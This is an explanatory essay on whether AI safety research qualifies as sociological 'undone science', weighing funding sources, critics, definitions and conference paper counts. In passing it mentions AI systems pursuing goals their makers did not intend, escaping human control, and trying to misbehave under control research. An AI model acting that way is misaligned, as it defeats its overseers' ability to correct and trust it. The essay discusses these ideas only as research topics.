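# Does AI safety count as "undone science" when its champions are rich donors and company insiders?

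## The question and its background

Sociologists use the term "undone science" for research left unfunded, incomplete or ignored that social movements or civil society groups say is worth doing. They treat the gap as political because governments, industries and movements struggle over what gets studied, and the groups with the least money and standing tend to lose. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) describes a case from Louisiana. People who lived beside refineries and chemical plants suspected that the emissions were making them ill, but found hardly any research on whether this was true. So they sampled the air themselves with cheap devices called buckets, which catch a few minutes of air at a time, whereas regulators who wanted a broad picture took a day-long sample every sixth day.

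AI safety research seems at first to qualify as undone science too. Its advocates say that far too few researchers do it, that the companies building AI have other priorities, and that a failure would harm everyone. But the refinery's neighbours had no billionaires behind them and no department inside the refinery, whereas wealthy philanthropists fund much of the research on AI safety, and some of the rest takes place inside the companies whose products worry the researchers. The concept of undone science may extend further than its founding cases suggest, or AI safety may be a different kind of thing whose advocates happen to make similar arguments.

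### Safety, present harms and capabilities

AI safety research, in the narrow sense, aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, above all through misaligned goals (goals their makers did not intend), loss of human control, or catastrophic misuse, such as help with a biological weapon. A typical question is how people can supervise a system more capable than they are. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, an early appeal for more of this work, argues that current methods depend on human supervision, which will stop being reliable once models surpass their supervisors. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe one proposed remedy, called debate. A model answers a question, another model, usually a copy, criticizes the answer, and the original defends it. A person who could not have checked the answer alone then decides which side won. Researchers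 hope that judging the argument takes less knowledge than producing the answer, and they can test whether it does.

Present-harms research, often called AI ethics, studies harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, misinformation and injury to users. *Brainrot* (2026) lists addiction and the loss of skills through daily reliance on chatbots among the risks that the field has overlooked.

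Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more. For example, it studies how much better a language model gets at mathematics when its developers give it more data and computing power. Companies have an obvious reason to fund this work. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, contrast it with both safety and ethics research, arguing that profit depends more directly on what a system can do than on restraint. Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, puts investment in capabilities at about 100 times the investment in alignment, the part of safety research concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The ratio can only be rough, because some work belongs to both categories. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it less harmful and also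 makes it a better product.

The border between safety and present harms is itself disputed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems belongs to AI safety, so work on bias, misinformation and privacy counts in full. They concede that many safety researchers treat such topics as marginal in practice, even though those researchers might well endorse the broad definition if asked. Policymakers have been inconsistent too. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treated discrimination as a safety issue, with SB 1047, a California bill that focused on mass casualties and very large financial damage. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", meaning an idea loose enough for different groups to cooperate around it without agreeing on what it means.

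The broad definition may well be better for deciding what to fund, but it doesn't help with the puzzle about donors and insiders because it puts researchers funded by billionaires in the same field as their fiercest critics. In practice, safety and ethics researchers mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that more than four in five collaborations stayed within one field. They sorted papers by lists of typical safety and ethics words, so some of the split may reflect vocabulary, but it is large enough to justify asking about the two fields separately.

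### Champions and critics

The champions of AI safety research include some very large donors. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, has directed $336 million to the field, and OpenAI has run its own grant programme since 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also employ safety researchers directly. The field gained much scientific prestige in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a short statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*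 (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a community with members across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, which gives it a regular say in debates about AI.

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics wrote alignment off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. So the label "undone science" might fit the field as it was ten or fifteen years ago but not as it is today, and an answer that ignores dates will probably be wrong about one of those periods.

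The critics are also a mixed group. They include AlgorithmWatch, a civil society organisation in Berlin, and academics who study science and technology. Among the academics, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that AI safety has put speculative, long-term risks ahead of harms that are immediate and fall unequally. Their survey drew 4,260 usable responses from AI researchers. Of those who named their single greatest worry, only 3% chose existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparably final outcome. The figure needs some care because fewer than 8% of the people invited took part, and they did so in the summer of 2024, before much of the recent progress in AI. A question about the greatest worry also doesn't show what came second. Another 4% named alignment and control, and about 11% named malicious use, a category that can overlap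 with the catastrophic misuse that safety researchers study. The survey does show that the most famous people warning of extinction were not expressing the profession's main worry.

Some critics have as much scientific standing as the champions. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a group of AI scientists prioritized present harms over the risk of extinction. Two of them, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, belong to Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, so the dispute is not simply between outsiders and a scientific establishment. It is often about how companies spend their money. A 2023 editorial in Science, *AI safety on whose terms?*, contrasted the companies' reported spending on safety research with their cuts to the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Strauss, Moure and colleagues later found in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance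 Research* that company researchers were concentrating on aligning and testing models before release, while attention to problems such as bias in deployed systems had waned.

### Why anyone would want the label

When donors are told that a problem is "neglected", they learn that few people work on it, perhaps because nobody thought of it or because it is dull. The word doesn't imply that anyone is to blame. Calling the problem "undone science" is a stronger claim, that the research is missing for political reasons and that doing it would serve the public.

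Frickel and colleagues take both parts from the work of their co-author David Hess, a sociologist. Hess was interested in missing knowledge that would have helped a movement confront an industrial or political elite whose policies, the movement believed, did not benefit society broadly. The reasoning is that research is expensive and elites set the agendas for public and private funding, so knowledge tends to grow where it suits privileged groups. Frickel and colleagues call this only a tendency, since elites disagree among themselves and some research gets by without large grants. Where the tendency holds, there is a case for public money to correct it. The people asking for the research also have a claim on sympathy, because they appear to be the weaker party.

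AI safety advocates would benefit from having their field recognised as "undone science". If the label fits, a grant to the field corrects a distortion produced by commercial interests, and the advocates' warnings deserve the hearing that the Louisiana residents struggled to get. Otherwise, they are one more group with a budget and a research programme that they have to defend on its merits. Researchers who study AI's present harms would benefit from the label in the same way, and more so if they could show that safety money had helped to crowd them out.

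Names have practical effects like these outside sociology too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundaries influence who counts as an expert and who is included in public discussions. A label that separates suppressed research from research that is merely unfinished has the same influence.

### Missing, valuable, undone

Arguments about the label tend to confuse three questions: whether the research is missing, whether it is valuable, and whether it is undone science. A person can answer yes to any one of them and no to the other two.

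Safety researchers disagree about whether alignment research is missing. Two of them argued in the 2026 post *PSA* that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any human. The exceptions they named were one small research centre, a newly announced group, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. They said most other safety staff work on things like testing models for dangerous abilities, assessing risks, policy, or controlling systems that might be misaligned. A reply to the post put the number doing direct alignment work at a few hundred, which its writer also thought was smaller than people might expect. The two sides disagreed mainly over whether making today's models behave well counts as progress on aligning superintelligent AI. Anyone who believes the methods will carry over would count many more people as working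 on alignment.

The total number of safety papers can hide this kind of gap. *Whose Safety?* (2026) tracks the topics of safety papers by year. Agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, is the study of what it means in general for a system to have goals and act on them. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, while the combined share of robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. Because the literature was growing, the number of theoretical papers may not have fallen as steeply as their share. Still, a theorist could accept that AI safety research is booming and correctly say that the research we most need has almost vanished.

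Whether more alignment research would be valuable is a separate question. *What just happened?*, a critical essay from within the alignment field, claims that no widely shared definition of "alignment research" still picks out work that is robustly good for the world. If that is right, a shortage of such research might be no great loss, and a surplus might do harm. The 100-to-1 ratio that Dickens reports does not settle the question, because it measures only how small alignment is relative to capabilities, and a field can be small because its work does not merit more support.

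Even if some piece of safety research is both missing and valuable, it could still fall outside undone science, because the term also depends on who asks for the research, why it is missing and whom it would serve. Research can be missing for intellectual reasons. One contributor to the discussion under *PSA* thought that theoretical alignment was in a slump because nobody could easily see how it applied to language models, which engineers had built largely by trial and error. A gap like that can persist without any elite wanting it to. Roytburg and Miller's point about profit is closer to what a sociologist would look for, since it ties neglect to the interests of powerful firms, but it applies equally to research on present harms.

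Two features of the definition also make a quick verdict difficult. It covers research left "incomplete", so a critic cannot refute the label just by pointing to a large grant. And it requires only that a movement or civil society group see a *potential* benefit to the public. Sociologists can record that claim without endorsing it, so undone science may turn out to be a waste of time once somebody does it.

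### A debate without a literature of its own

As of December 2026, no published text seems to apply the term "undone science" to AI safety. The closest texts are about computing in general. *What is ‘undone computer science’?* (Enguehard, Munch-Maccagnoni and Naibo, 2026) introduces a special issue of the journal *Philosophia Scientiæ* whose articles cover topics including lighter alternatives to deep learning and software designed for small-scale use. It cites a comparison between the large technology companies and the tobacco industry, which paid for research in order to steer it. On that view, company money in a field may be a sign that researchers aren't asking the awkward questions, which is nearly the opposite of concluding that a well-funded field cannot be undone science.

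Enguehard and colleagues also loosen the concept by allowing that computer scientists who notice overlooked questions in their own discipline can be dealing with undone science, even if no outside movement has raised those questions. If so, it hardly counts against AI safety that many of its champions are insiders. But the term then becomes much less informative, since nearly every scientist has a favourite question that colleagues ignore.

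A conference on the same theme met at the University of Luxembourg in March 2026. Undone Computer Science's *Conference programme* (2026) has a session on AI and includes talks that apply the term to the validation of models and to AI's rebound effects. Rebound effects occur when efficiency gains lead people to use so much more computing that the savings shrink or disappear. Kabbach, in *From human intelligence to artificial smartness*, refers to "the undone science of artificial intelligence" as a whole. AI safety does not appear in any of these titles.

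Anyone studying the debate therefore has to piece it together from literatures that rarely cite one another: the sociology of undone science, counts of papers and grants, studies of the AI safety community, and essays in which safety researchers and their critics accuse each other of having the wrong priorities.

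## What makes neglected research "undone science"

The phrase "undone science" is older than the 2010 paper that defined it through social movements. Hess, in *Mobilized Publics, Science, and Technology*, traces it to *Science Studies and Activism*, a 2002 article he wrote with three colleagues. Woodhouse, Hess and colleagues (2002) wanted more of their fellow scholars of science and technology to do work that activists could use. Many of these scholars studied scientific controversies, which is a poor way to find research that nobody has proposed, because such research has not caused any controversy. Woodhouse and colleagues gave the name "undone science" to socially relevant research that is "understudied, often because there is no group with both money and interest" in it.

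The word "often" leaves room for exceptions, and the article also allows for other causes, including cultural blind spots, the exclusion of affected groups from science policy, and the momentum of earlier choices. One of its examples, green chemistry, involves no protesters. Chemists can often make a familiar product by a less toxic route, as with a revised process for ibuprofen that no longer creates formaldehyde and cyanide. Woodhouse and colleagues thought industry was adopting such methods more slowly than it could have, partly because hardly anyone outside a tiny community of green chemists had heard of them. The people who noticed this gap were experts. Woodhouse and Steve Breyman, another of the four, had already asked in a conference paper whether green chemistry was an "expert social movement".

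The article was still openly partisan. The four used "activists" to mean "groups with relatively little institutional power", and added in a note that they might not count political action on behalf of people who are already privileged. They admitted that this line was hard to draw, since some critics on the left accuse the environmental movement of defending the privileged. These restrictions apply only to the activism they wanted to assist, not to undone science itself. They also conceded that nobody has a formula for the correct balance of research, so a scholar can argue that a society's pattern of research looks lopsided but can't prove that it is wrong.

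### From an absence to a "structured absence"

In 2010 Frickel and colleagues made social movements part of the definition. In their abstract, neglected research qualifies if movements or civil society organisations "often identify" it "as worthy of more research". This definition covers almost any gap such a group points out, regardless of why the gap exists or how rich the group is. On the next page they add that the movements see "potentially broad social benefit" in the research.

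Hess was more combative in an earlier book, from 2007, where he was interested in knowledge that could help a movement confront an elite. As Frickel and colleagues summarise it, the challenger (a group that disputes the research priorities set by those in power) may be defending society and the environment in general or historically disempowered groups. Hess also warned that problems may continue after the research is done, because the dominant people in a field may stigmatise the results and the scientists who produced them.

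Hess's 2016 book, also called *Undone Science*, gave a stricter definition. Raza's review *Science as Social Struggle* quotes Hess as saying that undone science involves "a structured absence that emerges from relations of inequality", which funders' priorities reflect. A gap that arose by accident, or because the problem was too hard, could meet the definition in the 2010 abstract but not the 2016 one.

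Hess sometimes defined undone science less strictly. In the book's chapter abstracts, it is a "systematically produced absence of knowledge" that movements consider "potentially valuable for achieving their goals". This definition still requires a systematic cause but not a public benefit, since a movement's goals may not be good for anyone else. Bell (2021), in *Symposium*, quotes a passage from the book about "counterpublics", groups that organise against an official view. These groups set out to document the risks of a technology and find that the research they need is missing or badly underfunded. On his website, Hess defines undone science more briefly, without mentioning inequality, as the systematic underfunding of research that could bring significant public benefit.

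Raza, reviewing Hess's book from a Marxist standpoint, thought it did not go far enough because it treats capitalism and social inequality as background conditions. The field has kept moving in the direction Raza wanted. Brown University's *Scott Frickel Publishes New Book* (2025) announces *Science and Inequality*, in which Frickel and a co-author set out to explain how inequalities relating to science arise. Anyone who uses the term "undone science" today will therefore probably seem to mean the stricter version, even if they cite the 2010 paper.

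In his 2016 book, Hess also classifies the groups that ask for such research, which he calls industrial transition movements. These are coalitions of activists, advocates, entrepreneurs and others who want an industry to work in a fundamentally different way. Some oppose a hazardous product or process, such as nuclear waste, and others promote an alternative technology, such as public transit. A third type tries to restructure organisations, for example by setting up credit unions, and a fourth seeks wider access to goods such as housing or treatments for under-researched diseases. Each type has its own undone science. People who want research on the dangers of AI most resemble the opponents of hazardous products, although many of them hope the industry will succeed.

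A movement's own list of missing studies can include gaps that everyone agrees to fill, which Hess would not call undone science. In *Undone Science and Smart Cities* (2022), he looked at American groups that opposed wireless smart meters, which report a household's electricity use by radio. Some of their activity consisted of publicising risks or doing their own research. Hess distinguishes the uncontroversial topics the groups named for future research from the deeper problems of undone science they pointed to.

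### Chlorine and the research nobody could finish

The 2010 paper brings together four exploratory studies. Three concern health and the environment, and Frickel and colleagues left open whether their findings would hold in other sciences.

For one of the four, Jeff Howard studied a campaign in the early 1990s to phase out most industrial uses of chlorine. He interviewed 27 people, including US and Canadian regulators, campaigners and industrial chemists, and read press releases, articles and congressional testimony. Chemical plants had contaminated the Great Lakes region with toxic, long-lasting chlorine compounds. Regulators restricted a compound only when a detailed risk calculation showed that it was harmful. Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, an advisory body shared by the two countries, wanted regulators to presume that the whole class was dangerous and leave companies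 to prove the exceptions.

Howard found that each approach left different research undone. A government that regulates substances one at a time can test some of the suspect ones, but it can protect the public only if somebody tests every one. There are tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of chlorinated substances, by-products and breakdown products, and they interact with living things in complicated ways. No government has the money or the techniques to test them all. Howard called such testing "undoable science", meaning research that a regulatory system presupposes but nobody can carry out with the means available.

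When science is undoable, campaigners who call for more research can undermine their own goals. Each time they demand a study of one more chemical, they support the idea that testing chemicals one at a time can work, and so support the system they want to replace.

Research on alternatives to chlorine was a more ordinary case. It was feasible, but industry had spent a century developing chlorine, and alternatives lacked both funding and a sizeable group of chemists to study them. The campaigners' programme also had a gap, because they left industry to work out which chlorine compounds were both irreplaceable and safe. Howard concluded that some gaps stay invisible until a challenger proposes a rival approach to regulation.

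The campaign failed, and both organisations dropped it in the mid-1990s. A 2001 treaty required countries to phase out twelve persistent pollutants, all of them chlorinated, but each was listed because of its individual record. Frickel and colleagues describe the commission as "prominent but marginalized". They count this official advisory body as a challenger because it had lost the argument over what to study, so a challenger in their account of undone science doesn't have to be poor or obscure.

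### Air samples and the wrong question

Gwen Ottinger worked as a technical volunteer for two groups, one in Oakland and one in New Orleans, that helped residents sample the air with buckets. She volunteered ten hours a week for each group at some point between 2001 and 2003. She also interviewed 13 people in California and more than 40 in Louisiana, where she talked to regulators, industry representatives and activists.

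Officials could accept the chemistry of a bucket sample and still dismiss the result. A federal laboratory had tested the device, and activists had their samples analysed by the same method that regulators used. But Louisiana's legal limits were averages over eight hours or a year, whereas a bucket catches a few minutes of air. When activists announced that benzene near a refinery in New Sarpy had reached 29 times the legal limit, experts rejected the comparison. The buckets did prompt some research by others. In the town of Norco, Shell began an extensive monitoring programme after residents found very high concentrations of toxic compounds. But the programme was designed around long-term averages, so residents could learn little from it about the bursts of pollution that follow flaring and accidents.

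A topic can have plenty of data but hardly any on the question people are asking, which is a good reason to keep the word "incomplete" in the definition. The total amount of air quality data can hide such a gap, and so can the total number of AI safety papers.

The research often disappointed the people who had fought for it. Ottinger (2026), in *Repairing Relations With Science*, reports that pollutant levels in samples were sometimes too low to detect, and that the permanent monitors activists had worked to establish sometimes gave unreliable data. Conclusive links between measured pollution and residents' illnesses usually couldn't be established. The residents could still be right to call the research undone, because they had claimed that it was worth doing, and research can be worth doing even if it gives an inconvenient answer or none.

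### Disputes within a movement

In Louisiana and around the Great Lakes, campaigners faced industry and government. But Sahra Gibbon studied a movement whose own members disagreed about what research was missing. She did fieldwork at a prominent British breast cancer research charity between 1999 and 2001 and again in 2005 and 2006, conducting more than 45 interviews and five focus groups.

British cancer research depends heavily on charities, which raise much of their money from the public. Many of the women Gibbon met had given time or money to this charity, which supported genetic research. Very few thought it was their place to influence what the scientists studied. One said that laypeople could not "make a significant contribution to what we should study". Others worried that giving patients a say might lower the standard of the research. A smaller group of activists elsewhere in the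 movement wanted more research on environmental causes of breast cancer, but such research remained marginal.

Frickel and colleagues describe this kind of split with terms from Matthias Gross, a sociologist who studies ignorance. "Nonknowledge" is a known gap that people think worth filling, and "negative knowledge" is knowledge they consider dangerous or not worth having. The smaller group saw the environmental causes of breast cancer as nonknowledge, while most advocates and the leading research networks may have seen them as negative knowledge, in the milder sense that studying them was a poor use of money. So whether the research counted as undone science depended on whom one asked, even among people fighting the same disease.

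Gross has a third term, "nescience", for things people don't know they don't know. Nescience can't be undone science, because a gap counts as undone science only if somebody has noticed it. Hess's chapter *Undone science and social movements* (2015) accordingly classes undone science as a known unknown.

Gibbon's study also suggests that civil society does not always support neglected research. The charity's supporters belonged to civil society, and their donations helped to keep research focused on genes. Bell describes a clearer example from Cathy Herbrand's study of mitochondrial donation, a technique in which doctors move the nucleus of an affected embryo into a healthy donor embryo. Patient groups and the Wellcome Trust, a wealthy research charity, joined scientists and clinicians in supporting the technique against a weak and disorganised opposition. According to Bell, this alliance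 drew attention away from the technique's known limits.

Scientists may fill a gap that most of a movement ignores. Gibbon noted that geneticists were becoming interested in how genes and environment interact, so they might come to support research on environmental causes.

### Movements that stop research

In 2002 and 2003, Joanna Kempner and her colleagues asked researchers from prestigious American universities what they had decided not to study because it was taboo, too contentious or politically sensitive. They held 10 pilot interviews and 41 full ones, in fields from microbiology to sociology. They chose the fields to find a wide range of experiences, so the study cannot show how common any particular experience was.

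The scientists sometimes avoided research because of formal bans, but more often because of an unwritten rule they had learned by watching a colleague get into trouble. These rules stopped studies without anyone having to cut a budget. Researchers who worked with animals described razor blades sent in envelopes, and one had resolved to use mice and fruit flies but never primates. Some alcohol researchers wanted to run trials of controlled drinking, in which alcoholics learn to drink in moderation, but held back because Alcoholics Anonymous had so successfully defined treatment as lifelong abstinence.

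Frickel and colleagues present these as cases in which movements create undone science, but the cases fit their definition badly. The people who wanted controlled-drinking trials were scientists at leading universities, and a lay movement stood in their way. If the trials count as undone science, the term also covers research that powerful people want and weaker people block. If they don't, the study is about negative knowledge, which is how Frickel and colleagues describe it elsewhere in the paper. They never choose between the two descriptions. The second seems better because it distinguishes movements that ask for research from movements that block it.

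Movements often call for some research and oppose other research at the same time, so it is useful to keep the two demands separate. Greenpeace wanted less chlorine chemistry and more research on alternatives. Frickel and colleagues also mention campaigns for moratoria on nuclear energy, genetically modified food and nanotechnology. Someone who wants AI safety research to grow and capabilities research to slow down is likewise calling one body of knowledge undone and the other dangerous, and could be right about one claim but wrong about the other.

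### Who asks, why it is missing, whom it would serve

These definitions and cases suggest three questions for judging whether a field counts as undone science: who asks for the research, why it is missing, and whom it would serve. For each question, some conditions are part of the definition, while others are only typical of the cases sociologists have chosen to study.

Since 2010, the definition has required an organised public of some kind to ask for the research. Hess (2022), in *Undone Science and Social Movements*, explains that he wanted to shift attention from the individual layperson to "mobilized publics", and on his website he includes doctors, engineers, entrepreneurs and inventors among them. A lone scientist who wants a question studied would not qualify. These publics are typically weak, but no version of the definition requires them to be poor or low in status. Frickel and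 colleagues list "divisions among elites" among the things that allow research to support a movement's views, so they expected some powerful people to side with the challengers. Hess later recommended looking for allies in neighbouring industries.

Frickel and colleagues were explaining how undone science sometimes gets done, and this allowance covers only elites who help a challenger. The word "challenger" also implies that somebody else has more control over the research agenda. A group can be rich and still lack that control, just as the International Joint Commission was prominent and lacked it. So the money behind AI safety doesn't settle whether its advocates are challengers, but they would have to show that others set the priorities they object to.

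The definitions differ most on why the gap exists. The 2010 abstract defines undone science without requiring any particular cause, although it goes on to describe the concept as a way to understand the "systematic nonproduction of knowledge". In Hess's 2016 book, a systematic cause is part of the definition, and in the passage that Raza quotes, that cause is inequality. The idea seems to need some systematic cause. Without one, undone science would include every problem that is just difficult or new, and Hess could not have separated it from the uncontroversial topics in his smart-meter study. Requiring the cause to be inequality is harder to justify, since inequality explains little about why alcohol researchers avoided controlled drinking.

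Frickel and colleagues' only requirement about who benefits is that a movement see a potential for broad social benefit. Their summary of Hess's earlier work mentions harm to "general society" as an alternative to harm to disempowered groups. Research that would protect everyone, including rich people, can therefore qualify, though help for the disadvantaged is typical and makes a claim more sympathetic.

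Undone science can be defined loosely or strictly. The loose definition requires a research gap, an organised public that points to it and a plausible claim that filling it would benefit the public. The strict definition also requires that unequal power over research caused the gap. AI safety has a fair chance of meeting the loose definition. To meet the strict one, its advocates have to show who benefits from the gap and how those people keep it open, which is much harder than showing that few researchers work on the problem.

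### A rich patient and a poor town

Two invented cases help separate these conditions from the sympathy that usually comes with them. Suppose a billionaire falls ill with a disease that hardly anyone studies, and pays a laboratory to look for a treatment. One sick person is not a movement, so the billionaire's wish alone doesn't make the research undone science. But suppose a patients' association had been asking for the same research for years, and drug companies had refused because most patients were too poor to buy a treatment. Then the research was undone science in the strict sense before the billionaire fell ill. Hess's own typology includes movements that seek investment in under-researched diseases.

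The gift does not change why the research was missing, though it may change how much is still missing. If the laboratory studies everything the association asked about, the gap closes. If it studies only the billionaire's rare variant, most of the gap remains, and the association may now have trouble persuading other donors that it exists. And if the billionaire keeps the treatment private, the research hardly offers a broad social benefit. These answers depend on who else wanted the research, what the money pays for and who gets the results, not on the size of the billionaire's fortune.

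Suppose a poor town asks for research on whether lead in drinking water harms children. The town has little power and a strong claim on everyone's sympathy, but its request doesn't qualify as undone science, because scientists have already studied the question extensively and the answer is yes. The town needs new pipes, and an official who commissioned another study would be wasting its time.

A group with little power may see more research as an obstacle to action. In California, for example, a 2017 law required regulators to monitor the air in heavily polluted neighbourhoods. When they presented their plans at a workshop the following January, Brian Butler, an organiser for the environmental health group Greenaction, told them, "We know where the places are." Ottinger recounts that Butler wanted regulators to reduce the pollution and feared they would study residents instead.

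The invented town might, however, have wanted to know how much lead was in its own water. If nobody had measured that, the general literature on lead would not help. The town would be in much the same position as the residents of Norco, who had Shell's figures for long-term averages but little information about peaks. Plentiful research is a reason to reject a group's request only if that research answers the group's question.

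### Computer science without a movement

Enguehard and colleagues loosen each part of the 2010 definition. They suggest that some questions go unanswered because nobody had clearly identified them before a protest movement did. Others are familiar to researchers, but political or industrial institutions have deliberately denied them money or recognition. Up to this point, their account is close to Hess's.

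They then add cases in which research can be neglected without anyone suppressing it or any movement objecting. One is the "hardware lottery", computer scientist Sara Hooker's term for how the available machines help to decide which ideas succeed. Companies developed graphics chips for video games and computer graphics, and researchers later discovered that they suited deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. An equally good idea that needed a different kind of chip might never have been developed far. Commercial demand shaped the outcome, so the cause is systematic in a sense.

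The call for contributions to the first conference on the subject, PhilEvents' *1st conference on Undone Science in Computer Science*, had defined undone science even more loosely, as questions neglected "for various reasons, yet demonstrably worthy of exploration". It lists civil society as one possible source of such questions, with the free software movement as an example. The possible causes of neglect include the limits of available methods, the blind spots of a dominant theory, industrial bias, a lack of social representation and "other factors". Because that last category is open-ended, no reason for neglecting research can disqualify it as undone science.

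Enguehard and colleagues do keep a version of the weak challenger. They describe computer scientists who question the values or effects of their own discipline and get little recognition for it, because colleagues think such work belongs in philosophy or sociology. Some questions are discussed only informally at conferences. These researchers' lack of legitimacy within their profession is a real disadvantage, but a much milder one than living beside a refinery, and a challenger in this sense can have a doctorate, a permanent post and a good salary.

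By that standard, alignment researchers would have qualified while most academics still considered their subject fringe. Enguehard and colleagues accept that the label is temporary, since research stops being undone once somebody does it. They imagine their own community as an incubator that works on neglected questions until an established field takes them over.

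## How much research on AI safety and on present harms is published

If research stops being undone once somebody does it, counting papers is an obvious way to check whether research on AI safety or present harms is still undone. Several groups have made such counts, which mostly show fast growth. Their totals for AI safety differ by a factor of up to about 200, so it matters how each group counted.

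### Safety papers at the main conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, above all ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post, covers all 55,794 papers these three accepted from 2019 to the summer of 2026, before that year's NeurIPS. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety (work on advanced models and misalignment), truthfulness and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

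Most of those papers are very recent. In 2019, nine of the 2,701 papers the conferences accepted were about safety, or 0.3%. The share rose to 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026, when 999 of 11,979 accepted papers were about safety. A safety researcher could truthfully have complained in 2019 that the main conferences published almost nothing on the subject, but that was no longer true by 2026.

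The growth has been very uneven. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, has 657 papers, and methods for training models to behave as intended have 457. Together they make up nearly half the total. Five other areas have fewer than ten papers each: control, or keeping a model safe even if it is trying to misbehave (9); strategy and forecasting (8); "model organisms", or models that researchers deliberately train to have some fault in order to study it (5); biological risk (3); and the welfare of AI systems (2).

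Some of these tiny numbers are probably too low. The language model could assign only one topic to each paper, so a paper about watching an untrustworthy model may have been counted under monitoring, which has 53 papers. The count also leaves out preprints, reports and blog posts, where a large part of safety work appears, according to the post. The post gives no error rate for the classifier, but the team behind it published the instructions and the model's reasoning for every paper, so anyone can check the classifications.

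### Setting ethics beside safety

The post has a yearly table for safety but none for the ethics and fairness class. The closest equivalent is in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), which used keywords to find papers on "responsible AI" at six conferences. These were the same three, plus AAAI, a general AI conference, and AIES and FAccT, which specialise in the social and ethical side of AI.

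| Accepted papers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety (language model, three conferences) | 101 | 370 | 744 |
| Security and safety (keywords, six conferences) | 276 | 521 | 641 |
| Fairness and bias (keywords, six conferences) | 212 | 408 | 462 |

The number of papers on fairness and bias more than doubled in two years, so research on this kind of present harm is not disappearing. Papers on security and safety grew only slightly faster when counted with Stanford HAI's keywords, but safety papers increased more than sevenfold over the same two years when counted with the language model.

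The two safety rows don't measure the same thing. In 2023 the keyword search found far more papers than the language model did, probably because Stanford HAI's category includes protection against ordinary cyberattacks. In 2025 the keyword search found fewer, even though it covered the same three conferences and three others. Perhaps the vocabulary of safety research has changed faster than the list of keywords.

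Stanford HAI, which uses keywords to identify responsible AI papers, puts them at about 8% of papers at the general conferences and reports that this share has stayed flat since 2019. If the keywords catch nearly all such papers, safety's share can only have grown if the share of other responsible AI topics fell, which is what safety's critics suspect. If the keywords miss many newer safety papers, the other topics may not have lost any share. The second explanation looks more likely, since in 2025 the keywords matched only 67% of the papers at FAccT and 55% of those at AIES, two conferences devoted to this kind of research.

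The fairness and bias category also doesn't cover all research on present harms. Stanford HAI counts privacy papers separately (248 in 2025) and has no category for injuries to people who use chatbots.

### Two fields of equal size?

Roytburg and Miller counted almost equal numbers of papers in the two fields. Of the 6,442 papers they examined from twelve conferences, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics and 609 were mixed.

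They began with 102,329 papers and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. On 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the keywords had a false-positive rate of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. So they had a language model read the 11,831 papers the keywords had selected and remove the irrelevant ones, which cut the set by nearly half. Two people who checked 120 of the model's decisions each agreed with more than 90% of them.

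This second step made the total much more reliable, but not the split between the fields, because Roytburg and Miller still sorted the remaining papers by keyword. Their safety keywords include "interpretability" and "explainability", and their ethics keywords include "transparency". Two papers about explaining a model's decisions could therefore end up in different fields because their authors used different words.

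The choice of conferences matters at least as much. AIES and FAccT supplied 1,349 of the papers, about a fifth. The nearest equivalent for safety, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, supplied 112. If every AIES and FAccT paper were purely about ethics, leaving out those two conferences would reduce the ethics total to 1,610, little more than half the safety total. Excluding the places where ethics researchers most like to publish would be a strange way to measure their work, but the calculation shows that the balance between the fields depends on which conferences are counted. Roytburg and Miller also had no data from ICML or NeurIPS for 2025, so they missed part of the boom in safety papers.

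In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. These totals are even closer, but they can't be used to compare the size of the fields. For ethics, they took everything AIES and FAccT had published since 2018. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted solely to safety, so they extended an earlier collection with papers from 35 organisations and some individual researchers. A longer list of organisations would have produced more safety papers, and including law and philosophy journals would have added ethics papers. The collection is more useful for comparing what the fields study. Ethics papers concentrate on injustice and tangible harms, and safety papers on risks that more capable systems might bring. Both raise concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

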